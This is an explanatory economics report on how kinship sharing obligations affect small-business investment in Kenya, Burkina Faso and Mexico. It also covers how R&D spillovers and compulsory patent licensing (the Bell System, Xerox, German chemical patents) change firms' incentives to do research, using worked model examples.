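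Grimm and colleagues also estimated that when tailors had to send more money home, their investment fell by more than the extra amount they sent. They infer that family demands reduce tailors' incentive to invest as well as the cash they have available. The estimate is imprecise, partly because the number of siblings only weakly predicts how much a tailor sends.

### Less reason to invest

Squires (2024), in *Kinship Taxation as an Impediment to Growth*, measured this incentive more directly among 361 small-business owners in Garissa County, Kenya. An earlier experiment by Jakiela and Ozier had shown that some Kenyan villagers would pay to hide their income. Squires adapted their method to estimate a separate kinship tax rate for each person.

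Squires's earlier research note, *Kinship Taxation in the Lab and in the Field*, describes the method. Each owner chose between $5 that the researchers would announce to the community and a smaller sum paid in secret. An owner who would accept as little as $3 in secret would give up $2 of the $5 to avoid the announcement, which implies a kinship tax of 40 per cent.

This is a marginal rate, the share of the next dollar that the owner expects to lose. An owner who has already given relatives a lot may be able to keep any further earnings, in which case sharing gives them no reason to invest less. The rate also excludes money that owners are glad to give.

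About a third of the owners gave up money for secrecy. In the research note, most owners had a kinship tax rate of zero, but one in five had a rate above 50 per cent. The owners with the most education and cognitive ability tended to have the highest rates. In an article for the news site allAfrica, *Kenya: 'Kinship Tax' Puts the Brakes On Business*, Squires reports that the most able men were three times as likely to face a heavy kinship tax as the least able.

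When relatives take the largest shares from the owners with the highest returns, money goes to less productive businesses. Suppose one shop could earn 30 per cent on new equipment and another only 10 per cent. If relatives take 70 per cent of the first owner's gain and none of the second's, the first owner keeps a return of 9 per cent and the second keeps 10 per cent, so the less productive investment gives its owner the higher return.

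Squires also used an earlier experiment that included all of these owners and gave cash to randomly chosen households to encourage primary schooling. Men who faced no kinship tax invested a large part of this cash in their businesses, but men who faced the tax did not. Women didn't invest it whether or not they faced the tax, so family pressure cannot explain why their firms stayed small.

The men's results suggest that a lack of cash was not the only obstacle, since men who faced the tax had received cash too. IGC's *Informal taxation in rural Kenya*, a summary of research on a different group of households, reports that families that received a cash transfer sent about 25 per cent more to other households, mostly relatives, but the increase was less than 1 per cent of the transfer. The men's relatives may therefore not have taken much of the money before the men could invest it. Sharing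 may still greatly reduce investment, even when payments are small, if people keep their businesses small to avoid requests.

The cash came from a random draw, so comparing men who received it with men who did not gives a sound estimate of its effect within each group. Squires did not assign the kinship tax at random, though, so a difference between the groups may reflect other ways in which men who faced the tax differed from men who did not.

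He uses a model of how owners would use labour and capital without the tax to estimate that kinship taxation reduces productivity among these firms by about a quarter. In the version in his research note, removing the tax would make most firms smaller and a few much larger. The share of workers in firms with five or more people would rise from 9 to 56 per cent, and total output would rise by 26 per cent. The size of these changes depends heavily on the model, which assumes that the best owners could run much bigger firms as well as they run small ones. The estimate also leaves out the value of the insurance that relatives provide.

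Relatives may ask for jobs as well as money. In a report on hiring in low- and middle-income countries, IGC (2025) suggests that family pressure is one reason employers choose relatives over people who might do the work better. An owner who expects to hire a less able cousin with each expansion has less reason to expand.

### Families that pay for investment

Relatives can also provide money that a bank would not lend. In *Firms, Kinship and Economic Growth in the Kyrgyz Republic*, Weber, Castaneda Dower and Gerber surveyed firm managers and found that receiving help from kin was associated with higher profitability, and giving it with lower profitability. Firms that relied heavily on kin grew more slowly than those that relied on them less, but faster than firms without any business network. These are correlations, but they suggest that studies of only the people who give money will miss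 some of the effects of sharing.

Researchers used Mexico's Progresa programme to study how money moved through whole families. The programme paid poor households if their children attended school and the mothers visited health facilities. According to J-PAL's research summary, *Family Networks, Consumption, and Investment in Mexico*, the government randomly chose 320 villages to join in 1998, and another 183 that joined later served as a comparison group.

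*Consumption and Investment in Resource Pooling Family Networks* (Angelucci, De Giorgi and Rasul, 2018) uses this experiment to study how relatives pool money. The researchers identified relatives by surname, since Mexicans have one from each parent. About 80 per cent of households had a relative who headed another household in the same village. The summary calls these households connected and the rest isolated.

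Money from the programme reached people who were not eligible for it. Food spending rose by nearly 23 per cent in eligible connected households and by 16 per cent among their ineligible relatives.

Connected eligible households then raised secondary-school enrolment by 7.5 percentage points and reduced child labour by 3.6 points. Isolated eligible households showed no change in either and bought cattle instead, but the increase in their herds had faded within five years, perhaps because they sold the animals in hard times.

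The likely reason is that the grant was too small to replace a child's wages. Even the larger payments for older pupils were only half to two-thirds of what a child could earn working full-time. Suppose the wage is 100 pesos and the grant is 60. A household that sends the child to school has 40 pesos less to live on now, in return for higher earnings years later. The household would struggle to borrow the 40 pesos, because a lender cannot seize an education if the family fails to repay, and fewer than 1 per cent of households in the area reported access to formal credit. Relatives could make up the difference.

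The discussion-paper version of *Consumption and Investment in Resource Pooling Family Networks* estimates that for every dollar a family network received, its members spent about 65 cents more on food and saved or invested the remaining 35. Connected families were still benefiting five years later. An earlier study of the same programme, *Insurance and Investment within Family Networks* by Angelucci, De Giorgi and colleagues, also found that extended families cut back less on their children's education after a loss.

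Villages were chosen at random, so it is fairly certain that the programme raised enrolment among connected households. It is less certain that relatives explain why isolated households behaved differently, because relatives were not assigned at random. Isolated families may have been newcomers or may have had different plans for their children. But the pattern of spending fits the explanation based on relatives well. Ineligible relatives ate better but did not reduce child labour, which suggests that families directed the money for schooling to their poorest members.

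### Why families in Mexico invested more

Both the Mexican families and the tailors had little access to loans, so a lack of credit alone cannot explain the difference. Where sharing moves the money matters more. In Mexico, some of it went to households that could use a small sum for a child's schooling. In Burkina Faso, relatives drew on savings that a tailor needed for a sewing machine. In Garissa, family demands fell most heavily on the owners who could have used the money best.

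The findings may differ partly because the researchers counted different things as investment. The studies of tailors and Kenyan firms measured business capital. But on average, 15 per cent of the money that tailors sent went towards education and another 6 per cent towards investment, so a tailor's family may have lost less investment than his workshop did. In Mexico, a researcher who counted only cattle would have found that families with relatives invested less.

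Connected families might also have chosen schooling over cattle because relatives can claim a cow but not an education. That would be consistent with a kinship tax, but it doesn't explain why the families directed help to the households that needed it most.

It may also matter whether people give willingly. The Mexican data show that money reached relatives, but not whether anyone demanded it. *Risk as Impediment to Privatization?* (Delpierre, Guirkinger and Platteau, 2019) compares compulsory and voluntary sharing in a model of a large farming family. The family works one field together and divides the crop equally, and each member also has a private plot. In a family of ten, a member who grows an extra 10 kilos keeps all of it if it comes from the private plot but only 1 kilo if it comes from the shared field, so everyone is tempted to work less on the shared field.

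Dividing up the shared field removes this temptation but also ends the insurance that equal shares gave to members who fell ill. Delpierre and colleagues show in a theoretical model that voluntary gifts can more than replace that insurance. Private plots make membership of the family more valuable, so healthy members are willing to give more to sick ones to stay in it. Gifts are most likely to exceed the lost insurance in large families, where free riding on the shared field is worst. In other cases, members give too little and the family does better to keep some land in common.

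Finally, relatives may give more readily when they can see what their money pays for. The Mexican families lived in the same village, where people could easily notice whether a child went to school, and the government made its payments conditional on attendance. A tailor's parents in a distant village cannot easily tell whether he put his profits into a sewing machine or spent them on something else. None of these studies tested this explanation. Being observed can also reduce investment, as it did among women in Jakiela and Ozier's experiment.

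### What credit and insurance can change

Access to credit should help most when sharing leaves an owner short of cash. A tailor who had sent money home could borrow to buy a machine and repay the loan from what it earned. Credit helps owners less when they expect relatives to take the gain. The men in Garissa who faced a kinship tax did not invest cash they had been given, so they would have had even less reason to invest a loan they had to repay with interest. Squires suggests that this may help explain why microcredit has produced only modest gains.

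In his doctoral thesis, *Kinship taxation as a constraint on microenterprise growth*, Squires (2016) estimated that the kinship tax did substantially more damage than problems in the credit market. He also found that the two reinforce each other. An owner needs both the money to invest and a good chance of keeping the return, so solving either problem helps more once the other is solved.

Grimm and colleagues suggest that health insurance could weaken the obligation to share with relatives. Expensive medical problems made up 29 per cent of the most serious shocks the tailors reported. They propose insuring both business owners and their relatives. If only the owner were insured, he would need the network less and could leave it, and his relatives would lose his support.

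Grimm and colleagues expect insurance to work better where people share mainly to protect one another. Where people believe success should be shared for the sake of equality, relatives would ask for money even if they had insurance. Squires's research note lists the effect of formal insurance on kinship taxation as a question for further research.

Formal insurance can also discourage self-protection. If an insurer pays half of every drought loss, terraces save the farmer only half of the losses they prevent, the same as when relatives cover half. The insurer could restore the incentive by charging less to farmers who build terraces, but it would have to check that they had built them.

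## How does shared research change a firm's reason to do its own?

When firms must share their findings, each finding helps more firms, but each firm has less reason to do research. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that people make the best use of information when it is free, but that nobody then has a financial reason to produce it.

Katz and Ordover (1990), in *R&D Cooperation and Competition*, add that sharing reduces both what a firm earns from a discovery and what it loses by making none. But Arrow pointed out that stopping findings from spreading also has a drawback, as did Spence (1984) in *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance*. Spence concluded that subsidies can work well in markets where findings spread easily. A subsidy pays for part of the research without stopping the findings from spreading.

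The small model in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988) can be used to calculate whether wider use of each finding makes up for the research that firms no longer do.

### Two firms that learn from each other

Two firms sell the same product at a price of *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is their combined output. Firm *i*'s cost of making one unit is

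*A* − *x*ᵢ − *βx*ⱼ.

Here *x*ᵢ is the firm's own research, measured by how much it lowers the firm's unit cost, and *x*ⱼ is its rival's research. The spillover *β* is the fraction of the rival's cost reduction that the firm also gets. It runs from 0, when the firm learns nothing from its rival, to 1, when it learns everything.

A firm that lowers its unit cost by *x*ᵢ spends *γx*ᵢ²/2 on research, so each further reduction costs more than the last. If *γ* is 2, a reduction of 10 costs 100 and a reduction of 20 costs 400.

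The firms choose their research first and their output afterwards. It is easiest to solve the second choice first. Each firm picks the output that earns it the most, given what the other produces, which leads to

*q*ᵢ = [(*a* − *A*) + (2 − *β*)*x*ᵢ + (2*β* − 1)*x*ⱼ] / 3*b*.

In this kind of market, a firm's output responds twice as strongly to its own unit cost as to its rival's. A unit of the firm's own research lowers its own cost by 1, which raises its output, but also lowers its rival's cost by *β*, which reduces its output. The net effect on its output is proportional to 2 − *β*. The effect of a unit of the rival's research is proportional to 2*β* − 1. This is negative if *β* is less than one half, because the firm then loses more from facing a stronger competitor than it gains from what it learns.

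Before research costs, the firm's profit is *bq*ᵢ². After them it is

[(*a* − *A*) + (2 − *β*)*x*ᵢ + (2*β* − 1)*x*ⱼ]² / 9*b* − *γx*ᵢ²/2.

A firm acting alone adds research until a little more would bring in only as much as it costs:

2(2 − *β*)[(*a* − *A*) + (2 − *β*)*x*ᵢ + (2*β* − 1)*x*ⱼ] / 9*b* = *γx*ᵢ.

The firms are identical, so both choose the same amount, *x*. Setting *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ equal to *x* and rearranging gives

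*x* = (*a* − *A*)(2 − *β*) / [4.5*bγ* − (2 − *β*)(1 + *β*)].

Now suppose that the firms choose their research together to maximise their combined profit, but still compete when they sell. They count the effect of each firm's research on both of them, which is (2 − *β*) + (2*β* − 1), or 1 + *β*. This replaces 2 − *β* in the condition above, and each firm's research becomes

*x* = (*a* − *A*)(1 + *β*) / [4.5*bγ* − (1 + *β*)²].

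The joint amount is larger when 1 + *β* is greater than 2 − *β*, or when *β* is more than one half. Each firm also starts to benefit from the other's research once *β* passes one half.

This example uses *a* = 250, *A* = 150, *b* = 1 and *γ* = 2, so each firm's unit cost is 150 before any research. A firm's total cost reduction is (1 + *β*)*x*, where *x* comes from its own research and *βx* from its rival's.

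| Spillover *β* | Research per firm, acting alone | Total cost reduction, acting alone | Research per firm, chosen jointly | Total cost reduction, chosen jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 22.2 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 40.0 | 80.0 |

In this example, firms that act alone always do less research as sharing increases. But the total reduction in each firm's unit cost, from its own research and its rival's, rises until the spillover reaches one half, then falls. With full sharing, each firm does half as much research as with no sharing and gets the other half from its rival, so its unit cost is the same in both cases.

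A joint decision on research is harmful when nothing spills over. Each firm's research then mainly takes sales from the other, so both can save money by agreeing to do less. In the example, their research falls by more than half, from 28.6 to 12.5. In a correction to their original article, D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) state that when spillovers are small, firms acting alone come closest to the socially best amount of research. A typing error in the original had led them to say this of firms that collude on both research and output.

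Even then, the firms do too little research. In the example, the socially best amount is 33.3 per firm with no spillover and 85.7 with a spillover of one half, assuming that the firms also produce the socially best output.

### Sharing results compared with sharing costs

A law that made both firms disclose all their findings would raise *β* to 1. The law's effect depends on how much the firms were already learning from each other.

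If the two firms had previously been learning nothing from each other's research, the law would leave their unit costs and the price unchanged. Each firm would cut its research spending from 816 to 204, and its profit would rise from 1,020 to 1,633. The drop in private research is no loss here, because the firms had been paying for the same improvement twice.

If half of each firm's findings already reached the other before the law, the same law would lower the total cost reduction from 33.3 to 28.6 and raise the price from 161.1 to 164.3. Customers would lose about 277 and the firms would together gain about 302, a small net gain to society of about 25.

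Neither version of the law pays for research. Suppose a law also made the firms split the combined research bill equally, while each still decided how much research to do. With full sharing, both firms would then benefit equally from any research and pay equally for it. The amount that is best for one firm is therefore best for both, and each chooses 40, the same as under a joint decision. An online summary of a related model, *Katz (1986)* (2016), gives the general rule for an industry of *n* firms. If they share all their findings, each should pay 1/*n* of the cost of its own research, and its partners should pay the rest.

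The example can also be solved for firms that split their research costs without sharing more of their results. The table starts from a spillover of one half.

| What the law makes firms share | Research per firm | Total cost reduction | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.2 | 33.3 | 161.1 | 1,481 |
| Results only | 14.3 | 28.6 | 164.3 | 1,633 |
| Costs only | 66.7 | 100.0 | 116.7 | 0 |
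| Results and costs | 40.0 | 80.0 | 130.0 | 2,000 |

Sharing costs but not results triples research, because each firm pays only half the cost of its own research. But each firm must also pay half the cost of its rival's, and the two spend so much that they make no profit. Customers benefit greatly, but firms would never agree to this arrangement. Sharing both costs and results is better for the firms and their customers than sharing nothing or only results.

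A cost-sharing law also depends on honest accounts, because a firm that can pass on half of its research bill has a reason to count other spending as research. Katz and Ordover report a similar problem with a US tax credit introduced in 1981. The research spending that companies reported rose far more on their tax forms than in a *Business Week* survey.

Firms that work together on research might also start fixing prices. If the two firms in the example shared everything and also set their output together, each would do more research (50 instead of 40) because they would keep more of the benefit. But the price would be 150 instead of 130. Joint funding works best for customers when the firms remain competitors in the market.

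### Which agreements help

In *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development*, Katz (1986) studied agreements in which firms share only their results, licensing them to one another without charge. He found that these agreements reduce innovation however many firms take part. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, by contrast, the total cost reduction is greater with some sharing than with none.

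The difference comes from what the models assume about diminishing returns. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, each firm's own research gets more expensive as it does more, so two firms that each do a moderate amount can achieve more between them. In Katz's model, a firm adds its rivals' findings to its own, and the gains shrink as this total grows, so a rival's finding directly replaces research the firm would have done itself.

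For example, a firm might want 100 units of research in total. If it receives 50 from a rival, it does only 50 of its own. If its own research also helps that rival compete against it, the firm may want only 80 in total, and each firm then does 40. Both have 80 units to use instead of 100, although they no longer duplicate each other's work.

Which assumption is more realistic probably depends on the research. If two laboratories are working on the same problem and one solves it, the other can stop, as Katz's model implies. If they have different specialists working on different parts of a product, the other still has just as much to do after one succeeds.

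Katz also studied firms that agree to share both the costs and the results of a project before they begin. He found that an agreement covering the whole industry tends to benefit society in four circumstances:

- The firms do not compete strongly with one another.
- Findings would spread between them even without an agreement.
- It is technically possible to share most of what they learn.
- The agreement covers basic research, not the development of products.

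If research cuts costs for all the firms in a market and they compete hard, they soon have to cut their prices too. Most of the benefit then goes to customers, so even firms acting together have little reason to pay for the research.

Katz and Ordover explain more generally that firms deciding together do more research when one firm's research raises the others' profits, and less when it lowers them. They apply this to a patent race. In a made-up example, suppose the winner gains 100 and the loser loses 20. One firm spends a little more on research, which raises its chance of winning by one percentage point and lowers its rival's by half a point. The rival's expected profit falls by 0.5 because it is less likely to win, and by another 0.2 because it is more likely to lose to the other firm. If the two firms decided together, they would take this loss of 0.7 into account and do less research.

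Now suppose the firms share what they learn along the way, so that the same spending raises the rival's chance of winning by half a point. The rival gains 0.5 and loses 0.2, so the firms do more research when they decide jointly. Sharing unfinished work can therefore make an agreement speed up research that it would otherwise have slowed.

Katz and Ordover also warn that firms that wanted an agreement in order to slow technological progress would want as many firms as possible to join. A compulsory agreement that covered the whole industry would include every firm. The public would then need some other assurance that the research was being done, such as a required level of funding.

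### When using a finding takes skill

The models so far assume that a firm can use its rivals' findings without effort. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued instead that firms do research partly to learn from others. If a firm must do its own research to be able to use its rivals' findings (an ability called absorptive capacity), then that research is worth more when there is more to learn. They showed that spillovers within an industry may therefore increase the amount of research its firms do.

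Suppose that a laboratory costs 30 and would produce findings worth 20 to the firm. Without any sharing, the firm doesn't build it. A law then makes rivals disclose findings that would be worth 100 to a firm able to use all of them. What the firm does next depends on how hard they are to use:

- If anyone can use the findings, the firm gets the full 100 with or without a laboratory. The laboratory still adds only 20, so the firm doesn't build it.
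- If the firm could get only 10 from the findings without a laboratory but 60 with one, the laboratory adds 70 in all, and the firm builds it.
- If the findings are too obscure for even a good laboratory to use, the laboratory again adds only 20.

Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, derive the same pattern in a more general model. A firm's own research helps it learn from others' findings only when using those findings takes effort but is possible. A law that required firms to explain their findings so well that anyone could use them effortlessly would spread the knowledge furthest, but would also remove this reason for firms to do their own research.

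The need for skill also makes the effective spillover smaller than the amount of disclosure suggests. Leahy and Neary discuss a formula by Kamien and Zang in which a firm's ability to use its rival's findings depends on how much research each of them does. Suppose both firms disclose everything and the findings are moderately difficult to use. A firm that does as much research as its rival can then use half of what the rival discloses. Each extra unit of the firm's own research is worth 1.25 units, because it also helps the firm to learn, while each extra unit of the rival's research is worth 0.25. The effective spillover is 0.25 divided by 1.25, or 0.2.

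This is well below one half. In a market like d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's, two firms that fully disclosed their findings would therefore do less research if they planned it together than if they planned it separately. Leahy and Neary conclude that absorptive capacity weakens the case for encouraging joint research ventures, even those whose members share all their information.

There is good evidence that absorptive capacity exists. Leahy and Neary cite studies of industries in thirteen OECD countries, of individual firms and of drug companies. Cohen and Levinthal's regressions also indicate that the effect of spillovers on research depends on how easily firms can learn. But this evidence does not establish that a compulsory sharing rule would increase research overall. The firm with the laboratory would also have to disclose its own findings, and it might lose more by doing so than the 40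 it gains by building. Aghion and Jaravel point out in *Knowledge Spillovers* that even where spillovers increase research, firms may still do less than would be best for society.

Firms may also carry out joint and private research side by side. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* finds in a theoretical model that the two reinforce each other when partners share information. When the model has two competing firms, joint research makes up between 20 and 80 per cent of their total research, and the proportion rises with the spillover.

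### Hiding results and changing direction

All of these results assume that firms obey the sharing rule. In the worked example with full sharing and no joint funding, each firm earns 1,633, which is more than it would earn with no sharing. But if either firm did the same research and secretly withheld its results, its profit would rise to 2,063 and its rival's would fall to 907. These figures assume that each firm knew the other's costs when it chose its output.

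Katz and Ordover note that firms rely more on secrecy when the law gives them weak rights over their inventions. A disclosure rule could have the same effect, since a firm that cannot stop its rivals from using a finding may try to stop them from learning of it. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin expect the results of general, early-stage research to be harder to keep secret than those of applied development. They suggest that economists treat the spillover as something that firms and laws help to determine, rather than as a fixed number.

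A firm can also obey the rule but change what it works on. Leahy and Neary mention several models in which firms choose the direction of their research and can learn less from each other the further apart their directions are. A firm that must disclose everything may prefer a project that is of little use to anyone else, even if a more general one would be worth more to the industry. This change would not show up in total research spending.

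### New competitors and larger industries

A sharing rule may also reduce research by attracting new firms. Suppose the two firms have each done 14.3 units of research under full sharing when a third firm enters the market, having done none. The law gives it everything the others know, so its unit cost is as low as theirs. The price falls from 164.3 to 153.6, which benefits customers. But the newcomer earns 1,033, while each firm that paid for the research earns only 829, about half as much as before. Firms that expected this would do less research. Making newcomers pay part of the cost of the earlier research would reduce the problem, but it would also make it harder to enter the market.

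Sharing results without sharing costs also becomes more damaging in a larger industry. In the same calculation with five firms, each does 11.1 units of research when half of its findings reach the others, and the total cost reduction is 33.3, the same as with two firms. If a law then makes them share everything, each firm's research falls to 3.2 and the total cost reduction falls to 16.1, compared with 28.6 for two firms. The drop is larger with five firms because each gives its findings to four competitors instead of one, and can rely on four others to do the research.

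## What happened to research when firms were made to share?

Governments have often forced firms to license their patents to others. Most of those firms seem to have kept up their research, and other inventors often built on the licensed patents. But telephone companies that had to lease their lines to rivals appear to have invested less.

A compulsory licence lets someone use a patented invention without the owner's consent, usually for a fee. The owner does not usually have to teach the licensee anything, and a patent rarely contains everything a manufacturer needs to know. Compulsory licensing therefore requires less sharing than the full disclosure in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model.

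### American companies under licensing orders

Between 1941 and January 1959, more than 100 US antitrust cases ended in compulsory licences. Scherer and Watal (2014), in *Competition Policy and Intellectual Property*, report that these covered an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 patents, or about 7.5 per cent of US patents in force in any given year. Most of the orders let the owner charge a "reasonable" royalty. Of 107 orders, 13 followed a full trial and the rest were settlements.

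When the telephone company AT&T and the computer maker IBM accepted such orders in 1956, the *Wall Street Journal* warned that the orders might deprive the country of new inventions. Nine Harvard Business School students, including Scherer, decided to investigate whether this was true. Scherer (2006) recalls in *The Political Economy of Patent Policy Reform in the United States* that they interviewed 22 companies, many of them under licensing orders. They also received questionnaires from 69 companies that held 45,500 patents, and analysed trends in patenting.

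The students found that the orders had done little or no harm to companies' decisions about research. But companies under an order patented fewer of their inventions and relied more on secrecy, mostly for manufacturing processes, which are easier to hide than products.

Companies don't always know or admit what drives their decisions. But those under an order had a reason to exaggerate the harm it did, yet they reported little. The sample included few start-ups, which may need patents more because they have no established sales network.

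In 1977, after figures on companies' research spending had become public, Scherer compared companies under licensing orders with others of similar size in the same fields. Those under orders spent more on research relative to their sales. This does not show that the orders increased research, because antitrust officials pursued companies with strong patent positions, which had probably done more research than their rivals all along. A company could even have cut its research after an order and still have spent more than its rivals.

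Other researchers asked companies what they would do with weaker patents or none. Taylor and Silberston found that British companies expected to cut research spending by 8 per cent on average, but by 64 per cent in pharmaceuticals. In 2006 Scherer wrote that these companies had been asked to imagine no patent protection at all, but in 2014 he and Watal wrote that the scenario was compulsory licensing at reasonable royalties. Mansfield and colleagues surveyed 100 US companies and estimated that the number of innovations would fall by 14 per cent without patents, and by 60 per cent in pharmaceuticals.

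### Why drugs are different

Most companies have ways other than patents to stay ahead of imitators. Scherer cites a Yale survey in which 650 research managers estimated how much a rival would have to spend on research to copy a major new product. On average, they estimated about 65 per cent of what the original inventor had spent if the product had no patent, and 85 per cent if it had one.

The managers also rated ways of protecting a new product's advantage on a scale from 1 to 7. Patents scored 4.33, being first 5.41, and better sales or service 5.59. A company that has to license its patents still keeps the other two advantages.

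In pharmaceuticals, most of the money goes into finding a promising molecule and proving in clinical trials that it is safe and effective. Scherer and Watal explain that once the results are known, a generic drug maker may be able to copy the product for a few million dollars, while the original company spent hundreds of millions. Being first can still help. One comparison found that an unpatented drug kept its market share and higher price as well as a patented one did. But that study covered products from the late 1950s, when developing and testing a successful drug cost only about $1 million.

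The surveys asked drug companies what they would do, and there is less evidence about what they have done. Friedman, in *Compulsory Licensing*, describes a talk about six US drug companies that had to license patents, usually as a condition of a merger. Patent applications visibly fell in only one case. Six cases with very noisy data are too few to show whether compulsory licensing reduces research. Merger conditions also tend to cover only the products on which the two companies overlap, so they may give a company little reason to cut its other research.

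### New competition for Xerox

A licensing order can also push a company to do more research by exposing it to competition. By 1975, Xerox had dominated the market for plain-paper copiers for 16 years and held about 900 patents. That year it agreed to license all of them. A licensee paid nothing for the first three patents, 0.5 per cent of its sales for each of the next three, and nothing more for the rest, so the most it could pay was 1.5 per cent of sales.

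Xerox expected new competition from Kodak and IBM, but the most successful newcomers were Japanese. Scherer and Watal report that Xerox responded by working harder to improve its copiers. They quote the memoirs of David Kearns, who later ran the company and recalled that Xerox had been judging new copiers against its own older models, a comparison that was of little use once other companies were making better ones.

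This is one company's history as told by its chief executive, and nobody can know what Xerox would have done if it had kept its patents. But the reasoning is plausible, because a monopolist that improves its product mostly replaces its own sales, whereas a company with strong rivals may lose sales to them if it doesn't improve. Xerox was also large enough to fight back, and a smaller company might have given up.

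### What other inventors did with Bell's patents

The best evidence on a single order comes from AT&T's 1956 settlement. AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, provided most US telephone service and made over 90 per cent of the country's telephone equipment. They also owned Bell Labs, where researchers had invented the transistor. The US government sued in 1949 to break up the group. In the settlement, Bell avoided a breakup but agreed to license all its existing patents without charge and to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

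Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) studied the effects of the Bell settlement in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*. The settlement opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3 per cent of all US patents in force. Bell had previously charged licensees 1 to 6 per cent of the net sales price.

A new patent has to cite the older patents it builds on, so Watzinger and colleagues counted citations. They compared 4,533 Bell patents published before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents from other owners. The comparison patents came from the same years and fields and had been cited equally often before 1949.

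The two groups received citations at nearly the same rate until 1954. Other companies began to cite Bell's patents more in 1955, a year before the settlement, but Bell had proposed the licensing terms in 1954, so companies could have known what was coming. From 1955 to 1960, each Bell patent received an average of 0.135 citations a year from other companies instead of an expected 0.115, an increase of 17 per cent. If the effect was the same for all 7,820 patents, that makes about 940 extra citations.

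Evidence from companies that gained nothing from the settlement supports this result. General Electric, Westinghouse, RCA and ITT already had agreements to use Bell's patents. They accounted for 12 per cent of all citations to these patents, and they did not cite them more after 1955. If Bell's technologies had simply become more popular, these four companies should have cited them more too.

Young, small companies and individual inventors increased their citations by 32 per cent, and everyone else by only about 6 per cent. Large companies had probably found it easier to negotiate with Bell before the settlement, and could offer patents of their own in exchange.

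Citations can rise without any increase in total inventions if inventors merely switch from one technology to another. Watzinger and colleagues therefore also counted all patents in the affected fields. In the first five years, the number grew by 25 per cent compared with similar fields where Bell had no patents to license. They estimate that the settlement led inventors to build on Bell's patents in inventions worth $5.7 billion in today's money. This is an upper limit, because they assume that none of these inventions would otherwise have been made.

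The increase did not extend to telecommunications equipment, the market at issue in the lawsuit. Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own factories and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. Rivals could now use Bell's inventions for free but had almost nobody to sell to. Watzinger and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the version they published in 2020.

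### What Bell did

Bell built on its own older inventions less often after it had to share them. Its later patents cited each shared patent about 0.006 fewer times a year than expected, a drop of roughly 30 per cent from the expected rate of about 0.019. Total citations from Bell and all other companies still rose by about 13 per cent, though this estimate is only marginally significant.

Bell's research as a whole held up much better. Watzinger and colleagues estimated how many patents Bell would have filed if it had kept pace with other established companies in each of its fields, and found that it filed only slightly fewer. AT&T's accounts show that it spent a steady 0.5 per cent of revenue on research from 1949 to 1960, while revenue more than doubled in the 1950s. Bell Labs grew from 10,000 employees in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960.

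Bell's research shifted toward telecommunications, which made up a growing share of its patents. This makes sense for a company that could no longer enter any other business. The same settlement imposed both that ban and the free licences, so it is hard to say which of them made Bell lose interest in its older inventions.

Few companies are in Bell's position, and there are several reasons why it could afford to be generous:

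- As a regulated monopoly, it could charge telephone customers enough to earn a permitted return on its investment, so it could recover the cost of research without selling licences.
- It had to license later patents too, but could charge reasonable royalties for them, and these were not very different from what it had charged before.
- It made no products in most of the fields where other companies took up its patents, so they did not take its customers.

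Bell had also feared being broken up. AT&T's shares rose by about 11 per cent relative to other large companies in early 1954, when news of a possible settlement was emerging. Investors may well have thought it worth giving away the patents to keep the group together. The settlement is therefore weak evidence of how a company would respond if it lost its patents and got nothing in return.

Bell did try to share less once it knew the terms. The free licences covered only patents published before 24 January 1956, so delaying a patent by a few months could allow Bell to charge royalties on it. From the first half of 1955, Bell's pending applications became less likely than those of other companies to be published, and Watzinger and colleagues conclude that Bell was delaying them.

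### German chemistry in American hands

In an earlier case, during the First World War, the US government confiscated over 4,500 chemical patents from German and other enemy owners. Between 1919 and 1926 it licensed 727 of them to American companies at below-market rates.

In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) asked whether American chemists went on to invent more themselves. They divided organic chemistry into 7,248 narrow fields, of which 336 had received at least one licence, and followed American patents in each from 1875 to 1939. New tariffs and better scientific training helped the whole industry, but only some fields had licences. Comparing fields with and without licences can therefore separate the effect of the licences from that of industry-wide changes.

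In fields with a licence, American inventors obtained 0.151 more patents per field a year than they otherwise would have, an increase of nearly 25 per cent on the average of 0.619. The headline estimate is lower, at 20 per cent.

American companies chose which patents to license, and may have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and Voena therefore repeated the analysis using all the confiscated patents that companies could have licensed, whether or not they did. The effect was only slightly smaller. They also looked at French inventors, who could not get these licences, and found no increase among them.

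Most licences dated from 1919 to 1922, but their effect on American patents became statistically significant only in 1927 and was strongest after 1931. For much of the 1930s, fields with licences had nearly 60 per cent more American patents than expected.

One reason for the delay is that the German patents left a lot out. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make the gout drug cincophen from the confiscated patents and could not. The German company BASF had withheld important details of the Haber-Bosch process, which turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia for fertiliser, and American companies needed almost a decade to work it out.

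Companies that worked with the licensed inventions themselves learned the most. Moser and Voena found that the chemical company Du Pont's own licences increased its patenting about four times as much as other companies' licences in the same field did. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument that a company needs its own research to use other people's findings. The licences had no detectable effect until after 1925.

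### How German inventors responded

Moser later co-wrote a study of the effects in Germany. *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2017) found that invention there increased by 28 per cent in the fields where Americans had received licences, compared with other fields. The team examined nearly 80,000 German patents in chemicals and pharmaceuticals, according to Queen's School of Business' *When Breaking Patent Rights Is Good for Innovation*.

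An earlier draft, *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Innovation?*, put the increase at 38 per cent. It also reports that the firms whose patents Americans had licensed began to patent more in those same fields. The field-wide increase alone could not show this, because it could have come entirely from other firms. In a summary of the research, Baten and colleagues describe a firm-level increase of 91 per cent. That is only about 0.4 more patents a year in each field, because firms had averaged 0.46.

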